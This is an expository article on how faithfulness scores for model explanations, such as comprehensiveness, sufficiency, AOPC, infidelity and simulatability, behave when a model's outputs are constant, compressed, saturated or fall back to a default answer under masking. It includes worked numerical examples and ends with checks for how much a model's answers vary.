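# Measuring the faithfulness of model explanations when a model's outputs barely vary

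## Faithfulness scores and how they are computed

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model gave a particular output, such as why a classifier labelled a film review negative or why a credit model turned down an applicant. Neural networks do not come with explanations, so researchers have built many methods to produce them. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews more than 110 for language models alone. People use explanations to find flaws in datasets, to debug models and to decide when to trust a prediction.

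Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Researchers usually measure it by removing the parts of the input that the explanation marked as important, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. Some models return almost the same output for any input, so a faithfulness score for such a model mostly reflects that constancy, however good or bad the explanation is.

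### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

A feature attribution gives each part of the input an importance score. For the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb", which a model rates positive, an attribution might assign +0.6 to "superb", −0.3 to "drags" and close to zero to everything else. A rationale is a subset of the input presented as the reason for the output, such as the single word "superb". Evaluators often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping its k highest-scoring features, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) do in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

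Large language models can also explain their answers in ordinary sentences. These explanations do not always point to particular words that an evaluator could delete, so in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had another model guess how the explained model would answer a slightly altered question, with and without the explanation. They credited the explanation with any improvement in the guesses.

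An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. They worry that a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend could mistake a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want evaluators to keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests. They also argue that someone who could see whether an explanation matched the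 model would not need the explanation. Because every explanation simplifies, they want evaluators to measure degrees of faithfulness rather than give yes-or-no verdicts.

The words a model cites as evidence can match human reasons more closely while having less effect on its predictions. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) had two language models label texts in several languages, cite the words that served as evidence, and explain the label in either the text's language or English. When Qwen2.5-7B explained its labels for Bengali sentence pairs in English instead of Bengali, the overlap between its cited words and human annotators' evidence rose from 0.375 to 0.507. On the Hindi pairs, switching to English lowered the share of predictions that changed when the researchers masked the cited words, from 0.719 to 0.461.

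### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed the pair of scores that later work treats as standard. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full input x. Write r for the rationale and x \ r for the input without the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

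sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Every term uses the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text. If the model classifies the full review as positive, this means the probability of "positive", even when the model would classify the shortened text differently.

Suppose the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.35 with the rationale removed, and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Higher is better, because a large drop means the prediction depended on those words. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Lower is better, because a small drop means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction. Either score is negative when removing text raises the probability.

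Neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness is enough alone. A rationale that consists of the entire input has perfect sufficiency but explains nothing. Comprehensiveness can be low even for a sufficient rationale if the input contains similar evidence elsewhere. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of an abusive Wikipedia comment in which the annotator highlighted one personal attack and missed another. The highlighted attack was sufficient for the model's prediction, but deleting it lowered the probability by only 0.001 because the other attack remained. The two scores can therefore rank explanations differently, even on ordinary models.

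The formulas do not specify how to remove words from the input. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, deletes the words and joins the remaining text, because many language models were not trained with a mask symbol. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, replace each removed word with a mask symbol. With either method, the altered text may be unlike the model's usual input, so part of the change in output may come from the unusual text rather than the missing evidence.

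Sufficiency scores are also easy to misread because papers differ on whether higher or lower is better. Carton and colleagues define sufficiency as 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(r)), so higher is better, and *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) and *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) use the same form. Under this definition, the film review's 0.05 becomes 0.95. The maximum also replaces negative differences with zero, which can change an average.

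Banerjee and colleagues depart further from the original definition. They define sufficiency as the share of inputs on which the model picks the same label from the cited words alone. Higher is again better, but a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 does not affect the score if the label stays the same. Readers can tell which direction a paper uses by working out the score for a rationale containing the whole input, which is 0 under the original convention and 1 under the reversed one. Sufficiency here means the original fall in probability, with lower values better, unless a particular paper's version is being discussed.

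### AOPC, with a worked example

Both formulas need a rationale, which is a set of selected words, but an attribution only ranks the words and has no natural cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues cut each ranking at the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. They also cut it at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words and averaged the results.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced this averaging in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* for heatmaps, which are feature attributions for images. They replaced small squares of an image with random pixels, starting with the most relevant square, and tracked the model's score for its predicted class as they replaced up to 100 squares. A good heatmap makes the curve of these scores drop early, which leaves a large area between the curve and its starting level. The measure is therefore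 called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

Edin and colleagues write it for an input with N features as the average fall over all N removals:

AOPC = (1/N) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x without the first i features in the ranking) ], for i = 1 to N

Here f(x) is the model's output. AOPC comprehensiveness removes features from most to least important, and AOPC sufficiency removes them in the reverse order. The reverse order measures sufficiency because it leaves only the top-ranked features, just as keeping a rationale does.

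A small model makes the arithmetic visible. It is one that Edin and colleagues use, with the weights in a different order:

f(x) = 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄

Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). When all four are present, the output is 1.0. Because the model is linear, the true importance of each feature is its weight, so a perfectly faithful attribution is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

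| Features removed | Output, most important first | Fall | Output, least important first | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Average fall | | 0.75 | | 0.50 |

AOPC comprehensiveness is (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.75, and AOPC sufficiency is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.50. Neither score looks perfect, even though the explanation is, because each average includes the early removals, when part of the evidence is still in place, and the last removal, which empties the input regardless of the order.

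If an explanation swaps the strongest and weakest features, x₄ is removed first, then x₂, x₃ and x₁, and the falls are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. Comprehensiveness drops to 0.525. In the reverse order the falls are 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, so sufficiency rises to 0.725. Both scores change as they should for a worse explanation, so AOPC works on a model whose output varies this much with its input.

The divisor differs between papers. Samek and colleagues count the untouched input as step zero, with a fall of 0, and divide by one more than the number of removals. With this divisor, the same model scores 3.0 / 5 = 0.60 and 2.0 / 5 = 0.40. Because the score can change while the explanation stays the same, comparing scores from different papers requires checking their formulas first.

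### Three ways for outputs to be narrow

A classifier usually outputs a set of probabilities over the allowed answers for each input. In one of Delaunay's test cases, the input is a hospital triage note, and the model divides a total probability of 1 among "immediate", "urgent" and "non-urgent". For faithfulness scores, the output distribution is the spread of these outputs across inputs, including the shortened inputs that the scores require. It is narrow when the outputs hardly differ. This is separate from how sure the model is about any one note. A model that always gives each category a probability of one third is just as constant as a model that always gives "urgent" 0.98.

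The simplest case is a model that gives the same answer every time. On *CARTE* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge about France, the language model Claire-7B mostly picked D when it saw no worked examples, and Luciole-1B mostly picked B. *RBCorr* (2026) reports that Llama3.1-8B never chose option 2 on tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. A repeated letter suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model is near-constant, meaning that its outputs hardly change across the inputs tested. The probability the model assigns to D could still vary between 0.4 and 0.9, and the scores above would reflect that variation.

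Outputs can also be compressed, meaning they follow the input in the usual pattern but on a much smaller scale. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) asked language models to grade 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. The grades rose and fell with the human ones (the median correlation was 0.53), but the median model's grades had only 0.62 times the human spread. Essays that people had graded 6 received 4.00 on average from the models, and those graded 1 received 2.15. A compressed version of the four-feature model would be 0.90 + 0.04x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.02x₃ + 0.01x₄. It still outputs 1.0 when every feature is present and ranks the features correctly, but its output never falls below 0.90.

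Saturation comes from the way classifiers compute probabilities. A typical classifier adds up the evidence for a class as log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and then converts the total into a probability p. When p is near 0 or 1, even a large change in log-odds changes it little. In Delaunay's illustration, deleting one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. If the same drop of 1.7 had started at log-odds of 0.85, the probability would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.30. When a model is saturated, deleting a few words from an input barely changes the probability of its chosen answer, but that answer can still differ between inputs. The model may assign a probability near 1 to "positive" for one review and to "negative" for the next.

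### Why people compare models

A narrow output distribution is mainly a nuisance when evaluating a single model. It becomes a serious problem when comparing the faithfulness of two models' explanations if one model's output barely changes with its input.

A hospital or bank choosing between two models of similar accuracy may compare their faithfulness scores to find the one whose explanations it can rely on. Auditors also have a legal interest in this comparison. Shanklin and colleagues point out that American lenders who refuse credit must state their principal reasons, and that these must reflect the actual basis of the decision, even when a machine-learning model made it. The comparison is also common among researchers. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies from leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC across models.

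Other studies measure how faithfulness changes with model size. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests explanations in which a model describes how its input would have to change for the answer to change, and finds that faithfulness rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Using their prediction test, Mayne and colleagues saw steady gains with size among six Qwen 3 models but no clear trend among proprietary ones. Neither study relies on AOPC. Comparing model sizes with deletion scores may be harder, because *RBCorr* finds that larger versions of a model usually spread their answers more evenly over the options than smaller versions do. A small model's explanations could therefore get worse deletion scores partly because the model keeps giving the same answer.

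Suppose model A's explanations have an average AOPC comprehensiveness of 0.40 and model B's have an average of 0.04. B's explanations may point to the wrong words, or they may just as well point to the right ones, and B's output would have changed by about 0.04 whichever words the evaluator removed. A reader cannot tell which is true from the two scores alone.

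## What each score returns when a model's output barely varies

### Constant outputs

The extreme version of model B is a model whose output never changes. Suppose a triage model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.98 for every note, including an empty one. Whatever rationale r an explanation selects, the full note, the note without r and r alone all get 0.98:

comprehensiveness = 0.98 − 0.98 = 0

sufficiency = 0.98 − 0.98 = 0

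If a model always outputs 0.98, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0, because each score subtracts one output from another. A model stuck at one third gets the same scores. AOPC averages such differences, so it is also 0. Even words picked at random get these scores. A comprehensiveness of 0 suggests that the explanation is worthless, while a sufficiency of 0 suggests that it is perfect.

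DeYoung and colleagues reported a similar result for a model that reads reports of medical trials and decides whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome. The model was a weak classifier, with an F1 score (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) of 0.429. Explanations based on attention, the weights a network gives to words while processing them, had an AOPC comprehensiveness of −0.002, and random rankings had −0.001. Yet attention agreed much more closely than random rankings with the evidence people had marked, scoring 0.506 against 0.014. On film reviews, where the model's F1 score was 0.970, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.129 and random rankings had 0.058.

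DeYoung and colleagues concluded that explanations of weak models tend to rank words poorly. An output that barely varies would produce the same association. A gradient-based explanation method scored 0.046 on the trial reports, so the output did vary a little. Attention may therefore have picked words that the model ignored, but its score of −0.002 is not enough to establish that.

### Compressed outputs

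A compressed model can be written as f(x) = c + e·g(x), where g is a model that responds normally, c is a fixed offset and e is a small scale factor. Then:

comprehensiveness of f = [c + e·g(x)] − [c + e·g(x \ r)] = e × comprehensiveness of g

The offset cancels, leaving the scale factor. The same is true for sufficiency and both versions of AOPC because they are also computed from differences.

Let g be the four-feature model from the worked example, with c = 0.95 and e = 0.03. The output now ranges from 0.95 to 0.98, and the true importances are 0.012, 0.009, 0.006 and 0.003. An attribution that lists these exact values is correct, and it has an AOPC comprehensiveness of 0.03 × 0.75 = 0.0225 and an AOPC sufficiency of 0.03 × 0.50 = 0.015. The table also includes the faulty explanation that swaps the strongest and weakest features.

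| Model | Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | Correct | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Responsive | Swapped | 0.525 | 0.725 |
| Compressed | Correct | 0.0225 | 0.015 |
| Compressed | Swapped | 0.01575 | 0.02175 |

Within each model, the correct explanation scores better than the swapped one on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Between models, a swapped explanation can score better than a correct one on either measure. The responsive model's swapped explanation has 23 times the comprehensiveness of the compressed model's correct explanation. On sufficiency, the compressed model's swapped explanation scores far better than the responsive model's correct one.

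Shanklin and colleagues use the same property to prove that dividing a model's score and its attributions by 20 multiplies each faithfulness criterion they compare by a positive constant, so the ranking of explanations stays the same. Explanation methods can therefore still be compared on one model after compression, but the result is more fragile. The gap in comprehensiveness between the correct and swapped explanations falls from 0.225 to 0.00675, which a little noise can hide.

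Carton and colleagues scored the same human rationales on several models. In five of six datasets, the rationales scored worse on sufficiency with RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than with simpler models such as logistic regression. They scored much better on comprehensiveness with RoBERTa. Since the rationales were identical, the differences came from the models. Both results look like the effect of a narrower range of outputs in the simpler models, although those models may also have relied on different words.

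### A default answer for masked text

Some models' outputs vary normally on complete inputs and barely vary only when an evaluator removes part of the input. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a classifier that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions, though the tumour was still visible. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an image classifier that predicted classes such as "crossword" or "jigsaw puzzle" whether the removed regions were the most important, the least important or random.

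The effect on the scores depends on whether the model's original prediction was the default answer. Take a detector of personal attacks that gives "no attack" a probability of 0.97 for any shortened comment. If it also gives a complete, harmless comment 0.97 for "no attack", comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0, as for a constant model. Now take an abusive comment that it labels "attack" with a probability of 0.95. After any removal, the probability of "attack" is 0.03:

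comprehensiveness = 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92

sufficiency = 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92

Every rationale now scores very well on comprehensiveness and very badly on sufficiency, the reverse of the constant case. The average over a dataset depends mostly on the mix of predictions. With explanations of the same quality, average comprehensiveness is 0.46 if the model labels half the comments as attacks, but 0.092 if it labels a tenth of them as attacks.

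Carton and colleagues found a real detector with this default. The human annotator highlighted nothing in one harmless comment, which ended "have a good one". This empty rationale scored 0.971 on their reversed sufficiency scale, where 1 is best, and 0.0 on comprehensiveness. In a fact-checking dataset, they found that removing the evidence had more effect when the model predicted "refutes" than when it predicted "supports". They suspected that "supports" was the model's default, and the gap closed once they adjusted for the model's output on an empty input.

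A default answer can spoil the explanation as well as its score. LIME explains a model's output by masking parts of the input and fitting a simple model to the resulting outputs. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that when masking pushed an image classifier towards unrelated classes, LIME's explanations became indistinguishable from random ones.

### Changed answers and raw outputs

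Some evaluators count changes in the predicted class instead of changes in probability. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) scores comprehensiveness as 1 when deleting the rationale changes the predicted class and 0 when it does not. It scores sufficiency as 1 when the rationale alone preserves the prediction, so higher is better. A constant model therefore gets 0 for comprehensiveness and a perfect 1 for sufficiency, whatever the explanation.

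With a compressed model, the result depends on where its narrow range lies. The model above stays between 0.95 and 0.98, so in a two-class task with a threshold of 0.5 it never changes its answer. The correct and swapped explanations both get 0 for comprehensiveness, which loses the small difference that the probabilities preserved. If c is set to 0.49 instead, the range becomes 0.49 to 0.52. Removing features in the correct order then changes the answer from the second removal onwards, which gives an average of 0.75. In the swapped order, only the last removal changes the answer, which gives 0.25. These scores are typical of a responsive model, even though the model is as compressed as before.

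Insertion scores start from an empty or blurred input, restore features from most to least important, and average the model's output over the steps. They subtract nothing, so the offset c no longer cancels. A model that always outputs 0.98 gets 0.98 for every explanation, and one that always outputs one third gets 0.33. For the four-feature model, the correct explanation produces outputs of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The compressed version with c = 0.95 scores 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.75 = 0.9725, and even its swapped explanation gets about 0.966. Insertion therefore gives a compressed model with a high offset a higher score, whereas comprehensiveness gives it a lower one.

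### Correlation and squared error

Faithfulness correlation tests the attribution values more directly. An evaluator removes many random sets of features and correlates each set's total attribution with the resulting change in output. Shanklin and colleagues note that this requires both quantities to vary. For a constant model, every change is 0, so the calculation divides by a standard deviation of 0 and the score is undefined. If software replaces the undefined score with 0, the explanation appears to have failed.

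Correlation does not depend on scale, so compression alone does not change it, and the correct attribution of the compressed four-feature model still gets 1. But compression makes the correlation more sensitive to noise. Suppose random replacement values add an error with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each measured change. When features are removed one at a time, the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.112 in the responsive model and 0.0034 in the compressed one. Over many measurements, the correct attribution's correlation with the measured changes would be above 0.99 for the responsive model and about 0.56 for the compressed one.

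This independence of scale may be why even strong degradation of image classifiers did not affect their faithfulness correlation scores in *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020). The paper degraded the classifiers progressively and measured the scores on 10,000 test images, removing 15 per cent of each image at a time. A poor classifier can still respond measurably to its input, and when it does, the correlation remains usable.

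Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the change in output that an attribution predicts for each removal and the change that actually occurs, so lower is better. With one feature removed at a time, the swapped attribution has an infidelity of 0.045 on the responsive model. On the compressed model, the error shrinks by the square of the scale factor, to 0.00004, so a wrong explanation looks nearly perfect. On a constant model, infidelity can distinguish a correct attribution from a wrong one, which deletion scores cannot do. An attribution of 0 for every feature gets a perfect 0, while an attribution of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) gets 0.075 because it predicts changes that never happen.

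### Counterfactual edits

Some evaluators test written explanations by editing the input and checking whether the explanation mentions the edit. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) searches for words that change the model's prediction when inserted into the input. A faithful explanation of the new prediction should mention at least one of the inserted words. A constant model's prediction never changes, so the search finds no usable edits and the test cannot be run.

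*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests explanations by removing one object at a time from an image. Its main score is 1 minus the share of all edits that change the answer without being mentioned in the explanation. If 10 of 1,000 edits change the answer and the explanations mention none of them, the score is still 1 − 10/1,000 = 0.99. A model whose answer never changes scores 1, the maximum. Many of the eight models tested scored close to the maximum, so the paper also reports the share of answer-changing edits that the explanations mention, which is 0 out of 10 in this example. When no edit changes the answer, the paper marks this share as not available.

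Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, objected to counting only changed answers. A shift from 49 to 51 per cent counts as important under that rule, while a shift from 1 to 49 per cent does not. They measure the total shift in the model's probabilities and correlate it with whether the explanation mentions the edit. Their formula can be written as:

score = (average shift when mentioned − average shift when not mentioned) / standard deviation of shifts × √(share mentioned × share not mentioned)

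In a compressed model, the factor e multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation, so it cancels. In a constant model, both are 0, so the score is undefined. A later version in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) correlates mentions with changed answers instead of probability shifts. That version is undefined whenever no answer changes, even if the probabilities shift.

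### Retraining and prediction by an observer

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes from the whole dataset the features an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy. The new model's output can vary even if the original's doesn't. Suppose the original model calls every film review positive, but a model retrained on the full reviews reaches 90 per cent accuracy, and one retrained without the highlighted words reaches 70 per cent. The 20-point loss shows that the words were useful for the task, even though the original model never used them. If training produces a constant model every time, accuracy does not fall and every explanation gets 0.

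Carton and colleagues, who retrained models on rationales alone, distinguish a rationale's "incidental" fidelity to an existing model from its "potential" fidelity to a model that adapts to it. Retraining measures potential fidelity, so it cannot fix a faithfulness score for a near-constant model that is already deployed.

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict the model's answers. Its simplest version is the percentage of correct predictions, as in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), where people looked at explanations of a bird classifier and guessed its answer. If a model always gives the same answer, an observer who has noticed this scores 100 per cent, with or without an explanation. Even when a model's answers vary with its input, the explanation may contribute little to a high score. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language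 models as observers and told them only the task and the class names. The observers' predictions matched the explained model's answers more than 70 per cent of the time on several datasets, although that model was wrong on half the test cases.

Sun and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an observer without explanations, as Mayne and colleagues also do. For a constant model and an observer who knows that it is constant, this gain is 100 − 100 = 0, and dividing it by the remaining room for improvement gives 0/0. Real observers may not know that a model's answers barely vary. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested, almost always chose the same class. Observers who saw one of its answers correctly predicted its answer to a similar question 65.7 per cent of the time, and 69.5 per cent when they also saw its explanation. Always guessing its usual class would have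 been correct much more often. Its gain of 3.8 points was the lowest among 18 models. But when the baseline was observers who saw neither the earlier answer nor the explanation, its gain was the largest in its family, partly because seeing one answer makes it much easier to predict a model that keeps repeating it.

The table gives the result for each score and each kind of narrow output, including saturation, where probabilities sit close to 0 or 1.

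| Score | Constant | Compressed | Saturated | Default answer when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and its AOPC | 0, looks worst | Multiplied by e, looks bad | Near 0 for small deletions | 0 if the prediction is the default, otherwise high |
| Sufficiency and its AOPC | 0, looks perfect | Multiplied by e, looks good | Near 0 if the rationale keeps enough evidence | 0 if the prediction is the default, otherwise high and so bad |
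| Changed answers, comprehensiveness | 0 | 0 unless the range crosses the threshold | 0 for small deletions | 0 or 1, depending on the prediction |
| Changed answers, sufficiency | 1, looks perfect | 1 unless the range crosses the threshold | 1 if enough evidence remains | 1 or 0, depending on the prediction |
| Insertion | The constant itself | Close to c | High once some evidence returns | High if the prediction is the default, otherwise low |
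| Faithfulness correlation | Undefined | Unchanged, but noisy | Noisy | Undefined if every removal has the same effect |
| Infidelity | 0 only if all attributions are 0 | Multiplied by e², looks perfect | Small if attributions are small | Mostly reflects the jump to the default |
| Counterfactual test, all edits | 1, looks perfect | Near 1 if answers rarely change | Near 1 if answers rarely change | Normal if edits leave no gap |
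| Counterfactual test, changed answers only | Undefined | Noisy or undefined | Noisy or undefined | Normal if edits leave no gap |
| Correlation of shifts with mentions | Undefined | Unchanged, but noisy | Noisy | Normal if edits leave no gap |
| Removal and retraining | Depends on the new model | Depends on the new model | Depends on the new model | Reduced, as the new model trains on gaps |
| Simulatability, percentage correct | Up to 100% | High if the answer stays the same | Normal | Normal |
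| Simulatability, gain | 0 for an informed observer | Near 0 if the answer stays the same | Normal | Normal |

### When there is nothing to explain

A comprehensiveness of 0 is arguably the right score for a constant model, because no word in the input affects the output and any explanation that points to a word is therefore wrong. By this reasoning, a correct explanation would give every feature an importance of 0.

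Some attribution methods can correctly report that nothing in the input affected the output. A catalogue of explanation metrics kept by DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists "completeness" checks, which require attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline. For a constant model that difference is 0, but scores of +0.4 for one word and −0.4 for another would also add up to 0. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, point out that SHAP, a widely used attribution method, also satisfies a "null player" rule, under which a feature that never changes the output gets no credit. SHAP can therefore give every feature of a constant model a score of 0.

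Many explanations cannot show that no word affected the output. Attention weights normally add up to 1, so some words must receive weight. Choosing the k highest-scoring words creates the same problem even for SHAP, because every word ties at zero and a fixed rule still has to pick k of them. If k is the average length of the human rationales, a constant model would get a rationale of about 82 words in a film-review dataset that Carton and colleagues describe, even if the attribution correctly scored every word zero.

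The honest explanation and the false one both get 0 on comprehensiveness and a perfect score on sufficiency. So even when the defender is right about the model, neither score is evidence about the explanation. The two explanations do get different infidelity scores, provided that the evaluator scores the attributions themselves and not a rationale made from them.

The defence also fails for compressed models, because their inputs do matter. In the compressed four-feature model, x₁ accounts for 40 per cent of the total movement, as it does in the responsive model, so an explanation that ranks x₁ last is wrong. Whether a movement from 0.95 to 0.98 is worth explaining depends on how the output is used. It makes no difference to a bank that approves every applicant above 0.5, but it could decide who gets a loan if the cut-off is 0.97.

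It can also be hard to tell from a test whether a model really has nothing to explain. When the attack detector labels a harmless comment "no attack", deleting words hardly changes its output, but adding an insult could. The prediction depends on the absence of insults, which no deletion can reveal. The result also depends on the choice of test inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues score explanations by how often inputs that share an explanation also share a prediction, so a model that gives one answer throughout the test data gets a perfect 1. They stress this dependence on the data and give the example of an animal recogniser, whose explanations can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

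A deletion score can be nearly the same for correct and incorrect explanations, whether or not the model has anything to explain. To two decimal places, AOPC comprehensiveness is 0.00 for a constant model, which has nothing to explain, whether the attribution is correctly all zero or wrongly credits "fever". It is 0.02 for the compressed model, which does, whether the explanation is correct or swapped.

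## Checking how much each model's answers vary

Seven checks measure how much a model's output varies using only its answers and probabilities, without its explanations. The evaluator should run them on the same inputs that the faithfulness scores will use, including the shortened ones, because some models respond normally to complete inputs but give one default answer when words are missing.

### The commonest answer and the entropy of answers

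The simplest check is to measure the share of inputs that get the model's most common answer. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, converted a small language model so that most of its weights could take only three values. The converted model scored 22.97 per cent on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 four-option exam questions. It answered "A" to 13,852 of the questions, or 98.6 per cent, so the score mostly reflected how often "A" was correct.

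The share needs to be compared with the correct answers, because a perfect model would also answer "A" every time if "A" were always correct. On each of three other tasks, the converted model gave only one label and still scored 62.7, 65.7 and 69.7 per cent, because that label was the most common correct answer. The original model had the same three scores, so the converted model seemed to have kept 100 per cent of the original's ability.

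Entropy takes all the answers into account. If pᵢ is the share of inputs that get answer i, then:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of a model's answers is 0 bits when every input gets the same answer and 2 bits when four answers are equally common. The converted model's MMLU answers have an entropy of 0.12 bits. Further training raised this to 1.76 bits, with 48 per cent of answers A, 18 per cent B, 9 per cent C and 25 per cent D, but accuracy was only 24.31 per cent, about what guessing would give. The original model chose D for 59 per cent of the questions and so had a lower entropy, 1.48 bits, but its accuracy was 44.72 per cent. High entropy therefore shows that the answers vary, but they may vary for reasons unrelated to the question.

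Papers also use "entropy" for other quantities, such as how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answered opinion questions as various personas, 50 times for each combination of question and persona. In 57 of 100 combinations the answer was the same every time, an entropy of zero, and in 80 one answer made up more than 90 per cent of the replies. A model can repeat the same answer to each question and still answer different questions differently, so screening requires entropy across inputs.

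The entropy of a single generated word is another measure, and it may not match how much sampled answers vary. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered "D" with an entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples for the same question gave four different answers. Sampling from a distribution with so little entropy would almost never produce that result, so the samples probably came from different settings than the entropy did. An evaluator who reports entropy should therefore also report the sampling settings.

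### Probabilities, logits and the ends of the scale

A model can give the same answer every time while its probabilities vary, as the compressed four-feature model does. The standard deviation of the probabilities across inputs measures this variation. The evaluator should compute it for one fixed class, such as "positive". If the evaluator instead used the probability of whichever class the model chose, a model that gives 0.99 to "positive" for half the reviews and 0.99 to "negative" for the rest would show no spread.

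Probabilities can hide variation when a model is saturated, meaning its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the evaluator should also check the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Suppose one model's probabilities range from 0.99900 to 0.99999 and another's from 0.500 to 0.501. Both ranges are about 0.001 wide, but in log-odds the first is 4.6 wide and the second is 0.004. The first model responds strongly to its input, and the second is near-constant. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits. The evaluator should compare such differences rather than individual logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A wide spread shows that the outputs vary but not why, and the cause might be the length of the text.

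A check for floors and ceilings counts the cases at each end of the scale. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) studied whether 11 language models' questionnaire answers predicted their behaviour. They counted results within 0.5 per cent of either end. In a task that measured how often models gave in to other people's opinions, 99.7 per cent of results were at the floor after questions about judging independently, but results covered the whole scale after questions about deferring when uncertain. Combining the two conditions would hide the floor, because the combined results would also cover the whole scale.

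In another version of the task, 45.8 per cent of results were at the floor and 54.2 per cent at the ceiling. The results varied widely even though every one was at an end of the scale, so the evaluator should report the two shares separately. This check also misses a model that always outputs 0.98, because 0.98 is more than 0.5 per cent below the top of the scale.

### Random deletions

Deletion scores depend on how a model's output changes when words are removed from an input, which comparing different inputs does not measure. To measure it, the evaluator deletes as many random words as the explanations will remove, then records how often the answer changes and how far the probability moves. Running the unchanged inputs a second time shows how much of that movement is sampling noise. If 200 random deletions never change the answer, the true rate of change is probably below 1.5 per cent (the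 upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3 divided by the number of trials).

DeYoung and colleagues' random rankings served as a similar check. They had a clear effect on film reviews and almost none on trial reports, which is a reason not to compare scores between the two datasets.

A model whose answer rarely changes under random deletions is not necessarily near-constant. If a detector's decision depends on one insult in a 50-word comment, deleting five random words removes the insult only 10 per cent of the time. An explanation that highlighted the insult would still get an excellent deletion score. Random deletions can also leave the answer unchanged when the input contains the same evidence twice. The opposite error can occur when a model has a default answer for masked text, since almost any deletion then changes its answer and makes it look responsive.

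### Shuffling the answer options

For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can shuffle the options and record how often the model picks the same letter as before. A model that always answers "A" picks the same letter every time. With four options, a model that chooses by content repeats its letter a quarter of the time, because that is how often the shuffle leaves its preferred option in the same position.

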